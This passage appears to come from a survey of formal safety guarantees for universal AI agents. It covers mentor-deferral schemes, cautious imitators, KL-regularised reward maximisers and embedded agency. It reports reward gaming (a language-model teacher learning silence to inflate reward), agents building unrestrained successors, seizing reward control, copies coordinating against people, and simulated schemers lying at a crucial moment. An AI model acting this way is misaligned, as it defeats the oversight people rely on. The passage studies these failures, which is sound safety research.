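A larger $L$ also prevents the agent from causing some later occurrences, so only a mentor can cause them. The agent can cause the $n$-th occurrence only if $n\log_2^2(n+1)$ exceeds $L\cdot2^{-K(E)-C}$. If $L$ is 1,024 times the minimum, the agent can't cause any of the first 37. After that, the agent may cause the event too, so a mentor who keeps making the same mistake eventually removes the protection against it.

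### How long the mentor has to act

Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the expected number of steps on which the agent's value is −1 or less is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)} .$$

With $L=2^{100}$, a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and $w(\mu)=2^{-1000}$, this comes to about $9\times10^{34}$ steps, which would take about $3\times10^{18}$ years at a billion steps per second.

This is only an upper limit, but the corollary on safety implies that the real number is also very large. The corollary applies to the event "the agent or a mentor takes an action", which a very short program can recognise. This event happens at every step, so its $n$-th occurrence is at step $n$. If $K(E)+C$ is 60 bits for this event and $L$ is $2^{100}$, the agent can't choose an action until $n\log_2^2(n+1)$ exceeds $2^{40}$. A mentor therefore has to choose every action for the first 1.2 billion steps,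 which is 38 years at one step per second. Covering catastrophes that take ten more bits to describe would make this period about 600 times as long.

The mentors' teaching periods add to this. In Ebtekar and Cohen's scheme, each one lasts $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps. After a million steps with γ = 0.99, a period lasts about 230 steps, and the agent has a 1% chance of starting one at every free step. Teaching alone would then keep mentors in control about 70% of the time. The share falls to about 4% after a trillion steps.

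In return, the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor, or better. For any ε above zero, the expected number of steps, out of the first $T$, on which the agent's value is at least ε below the best mentor's grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$. The comparison leaves out mentors that the agent hardly ever chooses. When $T$ is a billion, $T^{2/3}$ is a million, or 0.1% of the steps. Ebtekar and Cohen describe this as sublinear regret, but it compares the agent with mentors starting from the agent's current position, so it would not count an earlier fall into a trap.

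The full bound, which also contains a factor of about $L^2$, limits the sum of the squared gaps between the best mentor's value and the agent's. That sum cannot exceed $T$, so the bound is informative only when it is below $T$, which takes about $10^{191}$ steps with the numbers above. A large $L$ therefore strengthens the safety guarantee but makes the guarantee of usefulness almost uninformative.

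### Comparing the two guarantees

| | Pessimistic agent | Golden Handcuffs agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of caution | Worst case among the likeliest environments | Possible reward of −L |
| Safety guarantee | Holds with high probability | Holds with certainty if $L$ is large enough |
| Effect of a more complicated world | Weaker safety guarantee | None on safety, but a weaker limit on deferrals |
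| Mentors | One | One or more |
| Performance | Eventually matches the mentor, with no deadline | Falls behind the best mentor on a shrinking share of steps |

Ebtekar and Cohen present their agent as simpler, with a tighter safety bound. But the older bound has an advantage when an action causes a catastrophe only after a delay.

Suppose the Golden Handcuffs agent mixes two chemicals in what looks like an ordinary way and they explode. The explosion is novel, so the agent hands control to the mentor as soon as it observes the explosion. The mentor can then shut the agent down, but the damage is already done. To prevent the explosion, $E$ would have to be "an action that will cause an explosion within ten steps", and a program that recognises such actions has to predict how the world will respond to them.

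The environment $\mu_E$ already includes a full simulation of μ, so it may need only a few more bits to look ten steps ahead, if this doesn't take too long to compute. In the corollary for Golden Handcuffs, however, $K(E)$ has to cover the whole prediction, so if describing the relevant part of the world takes 1,000 bits, $L$ would have to be at least $2^{1000}$.

### Unsafe mentors, harmless novelty and complicated catastrophes

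Both guarantees protect people only if the mentors are safe, including in situations the agent has brought about. Cohen and Hutter give an example where this matters, though they use it to show that the agent doesn't simply copy its mentor. The mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails. Heads earns 1 and tails earns 1/2.

However close β is to 1, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time. An observer who tests the choices for bias will therefore become 99% certain that the coin is unfair. If the mentor made every choice, this would probably never happen. The theorem still holds because, with a high enough β, the agent very probably doesn't make the choice that convinces the observer. The mentor makes it by flipping one more head. In the same way, an agent might bring people close to a disaster and leave an ordinary action by the mentor to complete it. Ebtekar and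 Cohen also note that each mentor inherits the results of others' actions, and say researchers need to study how feasible it is for mentors never to cause a bad event.

Neither agent distinguishes harmful novelty from harmless novelty. An agent that designs bridges couldn't propose a longer span than its mentors had, if a short enough program could recognise such a span. Ebtekar and Cohen accept that this may prevent their agent from outperforming its mentors. More adventurous mentors would help, but someone would first have to establish that they were safe.

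The agents may still cause a catastrophe that is too complicated to describe briefly. For example, a program might need thousands of bits to distinguish a letter that will manipulate a particular person from a harmless one. The agents may avoid such harm if it requires an earlier step that a short program can recognise. If no mentor has ever written to this person, and a short program can recognise a letter to them, the agents won't write to them, even harmlessly. This protection ends once the mentors write to the person regularly.

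Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the Golden Handcuffs. A mentor who then takes over from the original agent may be unable to stop the successor. The corollary would rule this out only if a short program could recognise when an agent is building a successor and no mentor had ever done anything of the kind. These conditions are hard to meet for an agent that writes software, because its mentors write and run programs all the time.

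Like a safely interruptible agent, this one plans as if nobody will ever take over from it. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their design to be more robust because the agent's own calculations trigger the handover, so nobody has to notice a problem and press a button. But those calculations use an incomputable prior, so a real machine would have to approximate them. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) derived a more cautious threshold that makes an approximate agent with a limited lifetime defer whenever the ideal one would. Suwandi also gave a counterexample showing that agreeing with the ideal agent about when to defer does not by itself ensure that the approximate agent avoids the event in a particular environment.

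### Finite-time guarantees in simpler worlds

Researchers have proved stronger results about regret by assuming more about the world. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) assumes finitely many visible states and $N$ hypotheses, each specifying both how the world works and how the mentor behaves. It also assumes that the mentor never takes an action that lowers the best achievable long-run reward, and that in every state the mentor has at least a small chance of taking a best action.

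Kosoy's agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps, and then picks again. It takes an action itself only if every hypothesis it still considers gives the mentor some chance of taking that action; otherwise, the mentor acts. Because the mentor takes only safe actions, any action the agent takes itself is safe if the true hypothesis is among those it still considers. The agent drops hypotheses that become very unlikely, since a single far-fetched one could keep making it ask the mentor for help.

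As with Mentee, the agent's finite initial uncertainty limits how often it asks for help. The bound on its average regret per step, which includes the full loss from falling into a trap, shrinks in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ as the agent becomes more far-sighted. To make the bound ten times smaller, the agent has to look 10,000 times further ahead and may need about ten times as much help. The bound grows slightly faster than $N^{3/2}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses, so it does not apply to a universal agent, which has infinitely many.

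*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) allows infinitely many states, so the agent may never see the same one twice. Each state is a point in $n$-dimensional space. The paper assumes that the mentor's advice for one state is nearly as good in a nearby state, with a loss at most proportional to the distance between them. For example, what a doctor recommends for a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should usually suit a similar spot of 3.1 mm.

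The agent asks for help unless the mentor has already recommended the action it is considering in a state close enough to the present one. It also asks at random from time to time. Plaut and colleagues proved that its total regret over $T$ steps grows roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

and so does the number of questions. They measure regret by running the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting state. If the mentor goes to heaven on the first step and the agent goes to hell, the agent's regret is therefore $T-1$.

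The proof also covers catastrophes that nobody has defined. It uses a function that gives the probability that an action avoids catastrophe in a given state, and requires only that this function satisfy the assumption about nearby states. Over the whole run, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor's shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. The agent never observes rewards or catastrophes, so its behaviour doesn't depend on which function people choose. The bound therefore holds for every definition of catastrophe that meets the assumption, even one chosen after the run has ended.

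Average regret per step shrinks at the same rate. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, the formula gives:

| Dimensions | Average regret per step after a million steps | Steps needed to reach 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3% | $10^{8}$ |
| 3 | 18% | $10^{16}$ |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are very weak when states have many dimensions, and suggest giving the agent examples to learn from before it starts. They also assume that the agent can measure the distance between states perfectly, although reliable detection of unfamiliar situations is a major open problem. For a universal agent, it isn't clear what the distance should be, because two histories that differ in a single percept can have completely different futures in some computable environment.

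## Can a guarantee rest on imitating trusted people?

A designer who already relies on a mentor could drop the reward and build an agent that only tries to act as the mentor would. Anything this trusted person might do then counts as acceptable, so nobody has to write down human values or list catastrophes. Researchers call such an agent an imitator and the person it copies a demonstrator.

One wrong action can put an imitator in a situation the demonstrator was never in, where it has no examples to follow. Earlier theorems avoided this problem by assuming that the environment restarts, so the effects of a mistake don't last. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves guarantees for an environment that never restarts.

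### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Their imitator starts with a list of policies the demonstrator might be following, each with a weight above zero. The list can include every computable policy. Only actions that the demonstrator really chose change the weights. At each step, the imitator does the following:

1. It ranks the policies by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the policies above it.
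2. It takes each action with the *lowest* probability that any of the kept policies gives that action.
3. If the policies disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability θ, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose an imitator that handles email has kept two policies, and the demonstrator really follows policy B.

| | Reply | Forward | Delete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
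| Policy A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Policy B (true) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Imitator acting by itself | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Total, including the demonstrator's answers | 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.02 |

The imitator asks with probability 0.2. The probability of replying rises the most, to 1.2 times what it would be with the demonstrator in charge. In general, no action becomes more than 1 + θ times as likely, as long as the true policy is among those kept. The chance that the true policy ever drops out is at most α divided by its starting weight $w$. If $w$ is one in a million, α can be at most $10^{-8}$ for this bound to keep the chance to 1% or less.

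The design also deals with Wei Dai's worry about BoMAI that a scheming model might predict well for years and then make a false prediction at a crucial moment. A scheming policy on the imitator's list can only lower the probability of an action. While the true policy is also on the list, a false prediction can at worst make the imitator ask the demonstrator, whose answer then counts against the scheming policy. For this reason, Cohen's announcement of the result, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, recommended asking for help when plausible models disagree.

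### How often it asks

The theorem on questions is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Big]\ \le\ s,\qquad s=\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^{3}}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big),$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions. It limits the sum of the *cubed* probabilities of asking. As with BoMAI's limit on squares, the questions become rarer but may never stop. The theorem would allow θ to be $1/\sqrt t$ at step $t$, for example, which means about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

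Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a made-up travel agency. Three clients want restaurants with the right mix of four features, such as a Michelin star, and a client quits once the recommendations are clearly wrong for them. The imitator considered about half a million policies, with α set to $10^{-14}$. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked 487 questions on average, or about 4% of the times a client wanted a restaurant, and no client quit. If the policies started with equal weights, the theorem's limit $s$ would be about $2\times10^{50}$, so the imitator did far better than the theorem guarantees.

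### A numerical case of the bound on bad events

Small increases in probability compound over time. If θ is 1% at each of 1,000 steps, a sequence of actions can be $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator. A one-in-a-billion accident could then have a probability of up to about one in 48,000.

But nobody knows θ in advance, and the accident may belong to a rare run in which the imitator has to ask unusually often. The theorem allows for this. Let $B$ be a bad event within the first $t$ steps. Rearranged, the theorem implies that the imitator causes $B$ while the true policy is still on its list with probability at most δ, provided that

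$$P_{\text{demonstrator}}(B)\ \le\ \delta\,\exp\!\big(-(t^2s/\delta)^{1/3}\big).$$

In a very favourable case, with two actions, 1,000 steps, half of the starting weight on the true policy, and α = 0.005, $s$ is $9.6\times10^{8}$. For δ to be 1%, the demonstrator's own probability of causing $B$ must be below about $10^{-199{,}000}$. The total risk is then at most 2%, because there is also a 1% chance that the true policy drops off the list.

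Nobody could establish such a small probability for a human being. In practice, the theorem is useful for things the demonstrator would never do, because their probability stays at exactly zero unless the true policy drops out.

The theorem assumes that the demonstrator's real policy is on a list of candidates, but it doesn't need the same assumption about the true environment, because the imitator doesn't have to learn how the world works. It also assumes that the world and the demonstrator react to an action in the same way whoever chose it, which may fail if customers treat a machine's emails differently from a person's.

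### Keeping a reward maximiser close to a person

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source. A designer who wants more could let the agent maximise reward but require its policy π to stay close to a trusted "base policy" β. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)} .$$

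For a whole run, $a$ stands for a sequence of actions. The divergence is how much evidence an observer watching π should expect to get that π, rather than β, is choosing the actions. With natural logarithms it is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. If π always takes an action that β takes with probability $p$, the divergence is $\ln(1/p)$, which is 10 nats when $p$ is 1 in 22,026.

Limiting or penalising this divergence is called KL regularisation. It is attractive for safety because the divergence is infinite if the agent has any chance of taking an action that β never takes, so any finite limit rules that action out. A 1% limit on the more familiar total variation distance would let the agent take such an action 1% of the time.

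The budget still has to be small. Even if β were exactly the trusted person's policy, an agent with a budget of 10 nats could raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion outcome to just over 50%.

### Why a Bayesian model of the person can fail

The base policy is usually only a learned model of the trusted person. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025) that staying close to such a model may do little to keep the agent close to the person.

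Suppose the person never presses a red button, but the model gives pressing it a probability of 0.5%. An agent that presses it 0.5% of the time has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person. The model is still good by the usual standard, since the person's divergence from it is only 0.005 nats.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal model, the universal mixture ξ, after it has watched the person for any length of time. Suppose something happens that has never happened before, and call this event $E$. For any value $v$ below the best achievable, there is a policy worth more than $v$ whose divergence from ξ, over all the agent's remaining steps, is at most about

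$$\Delta = K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)+d\ \text{ bits}.$$

Here $U$ is the agent's utility function, $\xi(h)$ is the probability of the history so far under ξ, and $d$ is a small constant. The designer of the proof can choose $v$ so that $v\,\xi(h)$ is a simple number.

The proof takes any model of the person and modifies it to behave as before until $E$ happens, and then to search for a high-reward plan and follow it. The modified program is at most Δ bits longer and has predicted the person's behaviour equally well so far. The modified models therefore have at least a $2^{-\Delta}$ share of the total weight. A KL-regularised agent can exploit a possibility that it can't rule out, which the pessimistic agent would avoid.

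Suppose Δ is 60 bits. Sampling actions at random from ξ would produce this reward-maximising behaviour about once in $10^{18}$ tries. But a reward maximiser can choose it deliberately, at a total divergence from ξ of 60 bits, most of it at the start. As the behaviour continues, ξ assigns a higher probability to more of it, so later actions add little divergence. A limit that allows an average of 0.01 bits per step would permit this in any run longer than 6,000 steps.

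Simple behaviour is the hardest to exclude, because ξ gives more weight to short programs and "maximise reward" is a short instruction. More training data hardly helps. It affects Δ only by making the simplest event that hasn't happened yet more complex, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

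The theorem shows that a high-reward policy fits within the budget. To conclude that the policy is harmful, Cohen and colleagues also assume that the agent can get nearly maximal reward only by doing something like seizing control of its reward, and that it is clever enough to find out how.

### The silent teacher

They also tested the idea on Mixtral, a language model that had learned only to predict text. One copy, trained further by reinforcement learning, played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified model played the student. A program rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The teacher's total divergence from the original model could not exceed 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

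The teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then often said nothing either, which counted as a neutral reply and earned 0.5. Short exchanges also leave room for more rewards. If a normal exchange takes 50 tokens and earns 0.9, five of them earn 4.5 in 250 tokens, while 25 empty exchanges of 10 tokens each earn 12.5 in the same space.

As in the theorem, the teacher used most of its budget early to switch to silence, then needed little more to stay silent. With a budget of 20 nats, it also changed from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of empty messages stayed roughly constant at 10 nats and rose at 20.

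Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared pairs of conversations:

| First compared with second | First judged better | First judged more complex or unpredictable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model and 10-nat teacher | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Original model and 20-nat teacher | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher and 20-nat teacher | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat teacher stayed within 10 nats of the model but was more than 10 nats from real people.

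This is good evidence that a reward maximiser can steer a learned model into simple behaviour that people rarely show, but it doesn't test the whole theorem. Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian predictor, and silence is simple in itself, not because it maximises reward. The experiment also had only three runs with 20 nats and four with 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the teacher had learned too little.

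### Using the cautious imitator as the base policy

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing ξ with the imitator that takes the lowest probability among its kept policies. While the true policy is on its list, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. Putting a smaller number under the fraction in the KL formula can only make the divergence larger, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{imitator})\ \ge\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{person}).$$

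Any agent that stays within the allowed divergence from the imitator therefore also stays within the allowed divergence from the person. In the red button example, pressing the button is forbidden if even one kept policy gives it zero probability. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as going from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

If the kept policies disagree a lot, there may be no policy that fits the budget, and the agent then has to ask for help. The theorem that questions become rarer applies to the imitator alone, and a reward maximiser might steer towards unfamiliar situations where it has to ask more. Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator well enough for a large model. Using several models and taking the lowest probability might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, because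 the models might all miss the same possibility.

### What the approach gives up

A commenter on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected that the plan works only until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. You might reward an AI for curing malaria even if it took some steps that you wouldn't plausibly take. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this. They expect performance somewhat above human level and say they have no plan for reaching the highest level.

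Some proposals raise the limit but weaken the guarantee. Arbital's *Against mimicry* suggests imitating a person who has help from an AI, but people must then trust the AI as part of the demonstrator. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests predicting people the model has never seen, who might be more capable than anyone alive, but an imitator can't ask such people for help.

An imitator might also generalise badly. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, worried that an AI might learn that people plan, but miss that they plan only a limited distance ahead. It could then pursue human-like goals far more thoroughly than a human would. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply that nobody in the training data has ever taken over the world to make sure of finishing a task, so a good predictor can tell human planning from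 unlimited planning. Their reply is convincing for an ideal predictor with plenty of data, but Krueger was thinking of neural networks, which might go through a dangerous stage before they learn how far ahead people plan.

### One person and a million copies

Cohen and Hutter mainly argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who had it would accept human extinction, so an AI that took control and accepted extinction would be a terrible imitation of a human. They answer six objections, but none of them concerns the number of imitators.

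Much of the benefit of imitating people would come from running many copies. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen suggested recording a group of people in a house with a computer, learning their joint policy, and running very many fast copies of it. He asked whether the copies could police the world well enough to prevent dangerous AI.

Suppose a trustworthy person makes a disastrous decision once in a million working days. A million perfect copies, each working 100 times as fast, would do 100 million days of work every day and make about 100 such decisions. Copies also share blind spots, so all the others may miss a mistake that one makes. And a million copies that agree with each other could gain more control than any single person could, even if each behaved just as the original would.

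The theorem compares an imitator with its demonstrator in the same environment. The fair comparison for a million copies of the imitator would be a million copies of the demonstrator, working at the same speed and surrounded by each other. The recordings of a few people in a house contain little evidence about how such a crowd would behave.

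## Do the guarantees hold for a computable agent that is part of the world?

Most theorems about universal agents assume that the agent is outside its world, that the real world is among its hypotheses, and that it has unlimited computing power. A physical machine has trouble meeting any of these conditions. Its computer is part of the world, so people can damage it or switch it off. The machine may also have to deal with other machines like itself, and its calculations take time.

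### The anvil argument

AIXI's equation assumes that AIXI will choose all its future actions by the same calculation. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare this to playing a video game. The player presses buttons and watches the screen, but doesn't expect anything in the game to change how the player thinks. An anvil falling on AIXI's computer would stop its calculation, but AIXI has no hypothesis in which that calculation happens in the world and can be stopped this way.

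*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) defended Yudkowsky's view that such an agent might therefore destroy itself. A person who sees other people die can conclude that they too will die. AIXI can learn to predict what happens to people and other machines, but it has no hypothesis in which it is one of them. Bensinger suggested that if AIXI has noticed its camera lens getting gritty, it might expect to see more clearly once the camera is gone.

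A researcher who works on AIXI replied that the agent can avoid death without understanding it. In one computable environment, AIXI's observations go black when the anvil lands and it gets the worst possible reward from then on, which for its decisions is as bad as dying. The theory also covers damage, because a program can describe a world where a blow at step 718 makes the robot move its left arm whenever AIXI chooses the right.

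The dispute is then about probabilities. Suppose AIXI earns a reward of 0.6 per step. It assigns probability $p$ to getting 0 forever after dropping the anvil, probability $q$ to getting 1 forever, and the remaining probability to no change. It drops the anvil only if $0.4q>0.6p$, which means $q$ must be more than 1.5 times $p$. So AIXI would not destroy itself just because it fails to understand death. It would also have to expect some gain. But nothing guarantees that its estimates of $p$ and $q$ are sensible. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* notes that AIXI learns to predict well only for the actions it takes.

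Trainers could try to correct the estimates, for instance by lowering AIXI's reward as it approaches a cliff. Bensinger gave three reasons to doubt that this would be enough. AIXI would learn only which dangers its trainers notice. Small penalties near the edge don't rule out a large reward at the bottom. And AIXI might see that the penalties come only when a hand is near the button, and test the edge again when nobody is there.

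A commenter pointed out that children make the same mistakes and survive because their parents watch them. Bensinger agreed that every learner needs data, but he thought a child's mistakes come from ignorance and AIXI's from a bias in its prior, which might be permanent. Another commenter imagined AIXI running on several linked machines in different cities. When someone destroys one, AIXI loses its sensors and motors there, so it can learn that the machines are worth protecting. This is a good answer for partial damage, but AIXI still has to guess what happens when the last machine is destroyed. "The same as before" seems a simpler guess than most.

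One proposed repair, which builds on the same idea, changes how AIXI treats its past actions. Ordinary AIXI treats every action on its record as its own choice, even those that a fault produced. The modified agent ignores the record and recalculates what it would have chosen at each step. If engineers carefully interfere with its circuits, it sees its arm do something it didn't choose, and it can learn the physical laws behind the interference. There is a proof that this agent, with a computable fault in its actions, does exactly as well as AIXI would in an environment that contained the fault. The argument for extending this result from small faults to the effects of an anvil is only informal.

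One commenter said that an AIXI that breaks itself may be no more than a waste of money, but safety theorems have the same gap, because they concern only the actions that a policy chooses. If a fault or an intruder changes the software, the theorems no longer apply. The Golden Handcuffs agent may then stop handing control to its mentor, and the cautious imitator may stop asking for help. The guarantees about novelty offer some protection against the agent's own actions, but none against a cosmic ray or a person tampering with the hardware. For example, if a short program can recognise that the agent is opening its own casing, only a mentor can be the first to take that action.

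### Letting the agent predict its own actions

An obvious way to put AIXI inside its world is to have it predict its own actions the same way it predicts its percepts. Researchers usually assumed that this would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter knew of no detailed analysis, so they tried to prove that it would. In their version, Joint AIXI, each hypothesis is a program that generates the whole history, including the actions.

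An action then changes the agent's beliefs about the world, because hypotheses that predicted the action gain weight. Take a world where the reward is always equal to the agent's action, 0 or 1, and an agent with only two hypotheses:

| | Probability given to the action | Probability given to the reward | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The reward copies the action | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| The agent has habits, and the reward is hard to predict | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |

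Each step multiplies the odds in favour of the second hypothesis by 1.08, although the first always predicts the reward correctly. If every computable hypothesis were included and some program could predict the actions, a program that predicted both actions and rewards well would eventually be favoured. Wyeth and Hutter's counterexample therefore uses an incomputable sequence of actions. For this sequence, Joint AIXI never settles on the right prediction, even though the reward just copies the action. Ordinary AIXI learns to predict the reward in this world whatever actions it takes.

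The proof lets an adversary pick the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether Joint AIXI would ever choose them itself. In deterministic environments, the failure also disappears if one rescales the predictions to add up to 1, which makes up for the probability lost to programs that stop. Whether this also works in environments that involve chance is an open question.

The formal result shows that the most direct repair, Joint AIXI, can remove an agent's guarantee of accurate predictions. Mentee's guarantee that it will eventually match its mentor depends on accurate predictions, so a Joint AIXI version of Mentee would need a new proof. The result is much weaker than the informal anvil argument, since it doesn't show that any agent destroys itself.

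### Worlds that contain other universal agents

AIXI isn't computable, so a world with a second AIXI in it isn't either, and neither agent has the real world on its list. Adding the missing world doesn't solve the problem, because once agent 1 considers agent 2's policy possible, agent 1's best policy may change. Agent 2 then has to add that new policy to its list, which may change agent 2's best policy, and so on. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. Solving it requires a list of worlds that already includes the best policies of the agents who use the list.

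Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano supplied the main tool in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle $O$ answers questions about machines that can consult $O$ themselves. The question $(M,p)$ asks whether machine $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. If $M$ always gives an answer, the oracle has to satisfy

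$$P(M\text{ outputs }1)>p\;\Rightarrow\;O(M,p)=\text{yes},\qquad P(M\text{ outputs }1)<p\;\Rightarrow\;O(M,p)=\text{no}.$$

When the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

The oracle's random answers prevent paradoxes. Consider a machine that queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answers "yes", the machine always outputs 0, so "yes" is wrong. If it always answers "no", the machine always outputs 1, so "no" is wrong too. But if the oracle flips a fair coin, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

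The same thing happens when two agents predict each other. In matching pennies, one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ. If the first player were more likely to show heads, the second would show tails, so the first would show tails too, contradicting the assumption. The predictions are consistent only if both players show heads half the time, which is also the game's equilibrium.

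Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used such an oracle to build a universal agent in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). The agent's list contains every world that a machine with access to the oracle can generate, and its own policy can run on such a machine. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, these agents have the true world on their lists even when that world contains other Bayesian agents of equal power. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor extended the approach to all computable games, including those whose rules the players don't know, in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025).

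One reflective oracle is limit computable, so a randomised program can produce guesses about the agent's behaviour that eventually become right. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this is better than any result proved for AIXI without allowing a small error. But they consider it a serious limitation that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat a chance to improve its own hardware.

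Several safety theorems guarantee nothing if the true world μ is not on the list. The pessimistic agent's bound weakens as the weight $w(\mu)$ falls, and at zero it no longer rules out any catastrophe. Mentee's and BoMAI's theorems also require a positive $w(\mu)$. The safety theorem for Golden Handcuffs and the theorems about the imitator still hold, because they don't require μ to be on a list. Switching to a reflective oracle might restore the other guarantees, but each would need a new proof. BoMAI's would be especially awkward because its prior counts memory cells, and it isn't obvious how many cells an oracle call should count as.

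### Agents that treat themselves as part of the world

An agent with a reflective oracle can still keep its own policy separate from the world it predicts, but the agents that Meulemans and colleagues designed do not. Their hypotheses are "universes", programs that generate the agent's actions and percepts together, as in Joint AIXI. Unlike Joint AIXI's hypotheses, theirs provably include the universes that such agents live in.

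Meulemans and colleagues proved this both with a reflective oracle and with a new kind of oracle, which answers questions about the predictions of the agent's own Bayes mixture. When a program gets stuck, a reflective oracle may assign its probability to either answer. The new oracle leaves that probability out, as Solomonoff did, but it requires all the agents to share one prior, and they can't plan infinitely far ahead.

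These agents treat their own actions as evidence about the world, and the universal prior supports this by giving more weight to combinations of policy and environment that share code. Suppose a policy and an environment each take 1,000 bits to describe but have 900 bits of code in common. Describing both together takes only about 1,100 bits, so the prior gives the combination roughly $2^{900}$ times the weight it would have if they shared no code. An agent can therefore expect similar agents to act as it does, and may cooperate with its copy where AIXI-tl would not. Meulemans and colleagues hope that AIs built on one model could coordinate this way with little communication. Copies of an unsafe agent could coordinate against people in the same way.

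An agent that counts its own universe among the possibilities can still act badly. Meulemans and colleagues proved that for any fixed number of planning steps, there are a universal machine and a computable environment for which the agent never settles on the best response to its own beliefs. Dogmatic priors also cause more trouble for an embedded agent than for AIXI. AIXI may believe that pressing the right button causes disaster, while an embedded agent may treat the fact that it is about to press the button as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

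Agents that plan further and further ahead provably converge to a kind of equilibrium, in which each agent does nearly as well as its own beliefs allow. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions that nobody tries. The agents must consult the same oracle, which in effect settles their predictions of each other in advance. It is still unknown how such an agent could safely change its own code or goal, so the theory doesn't yet extend the result that realistic agents keep their original goal.

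### Hypotheses run by strategic reasoners

A list of hypotheses that includes the true one can also include some in which beings deliberately mislead the agent. Wei Dai worried that, for BoMAI, beings in a simulated universe might predict well for years and then lie. His worry is one version of a more general argument that Paul Christiano set out in 2016, which gives a reason why such a hypothesis might start with more weight than an honest one.

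A program that predicts what a camera will see by simulating our universe needs the laws of physics and directions for finding the camera, which may be very long. A competing program that simulates a different, simple universe doesn't need to contain those directions, because the beings who evolve there can reason about which agents rely on the universal prior and are worth influencing.

Some invented numbers show where the argument could fail. Suppose the honest program needs 500 bits for physics and 500 for directions, while the other universe needs 400 bits for its laws and 100 to locate the place where its inhabitants write their predictions. If the inhabitants devote a thousandth of their effort to our agent, that adds 10 bits. The total is then 510 bits, and their hypothesis starts with $2^{490}$ times the weight of the honest one. But if they have to spread their effort evenly over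 $2^{600}$ possible targets, the total is 1,100 bits, and the honest program starts with $2^{100}$ times the weight of their hypothesis.

Nobody knows which case is more realistic. The beings would need a motive, and they would have to guess which universal machine the agent's prior uses. They would also have to simulate our world accurately, which takes a great deal of computation. The ordinary universal prior doesn't give less weight to programs that need more computation, so this last difficulty helps protect the agent only if the designer chooses a prior that does.

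Solomonoff's theorem limits how often such beings could succeed, because its bound on the total expected error covers deliberate errors too. But the bound still allows the one false prediction they might need. The argument is therefore most troubling for agents that act on an average of their hypotheses, like AIXI, or on the most probable one, like BoMAI. The pessimistic agent rates a plan by the lowest value that any sufficiently probable hypothesis gives it. While the true environment is among those hypotheses, a hostile one can make the agent more cautious but can't make it accept a plan that has a low expected value in the true environment. With Golden Handcuffs, a hostile hypothesis can't predict a reward above 1, so it can't outweigh the risk of receiving −L in a novel situation.

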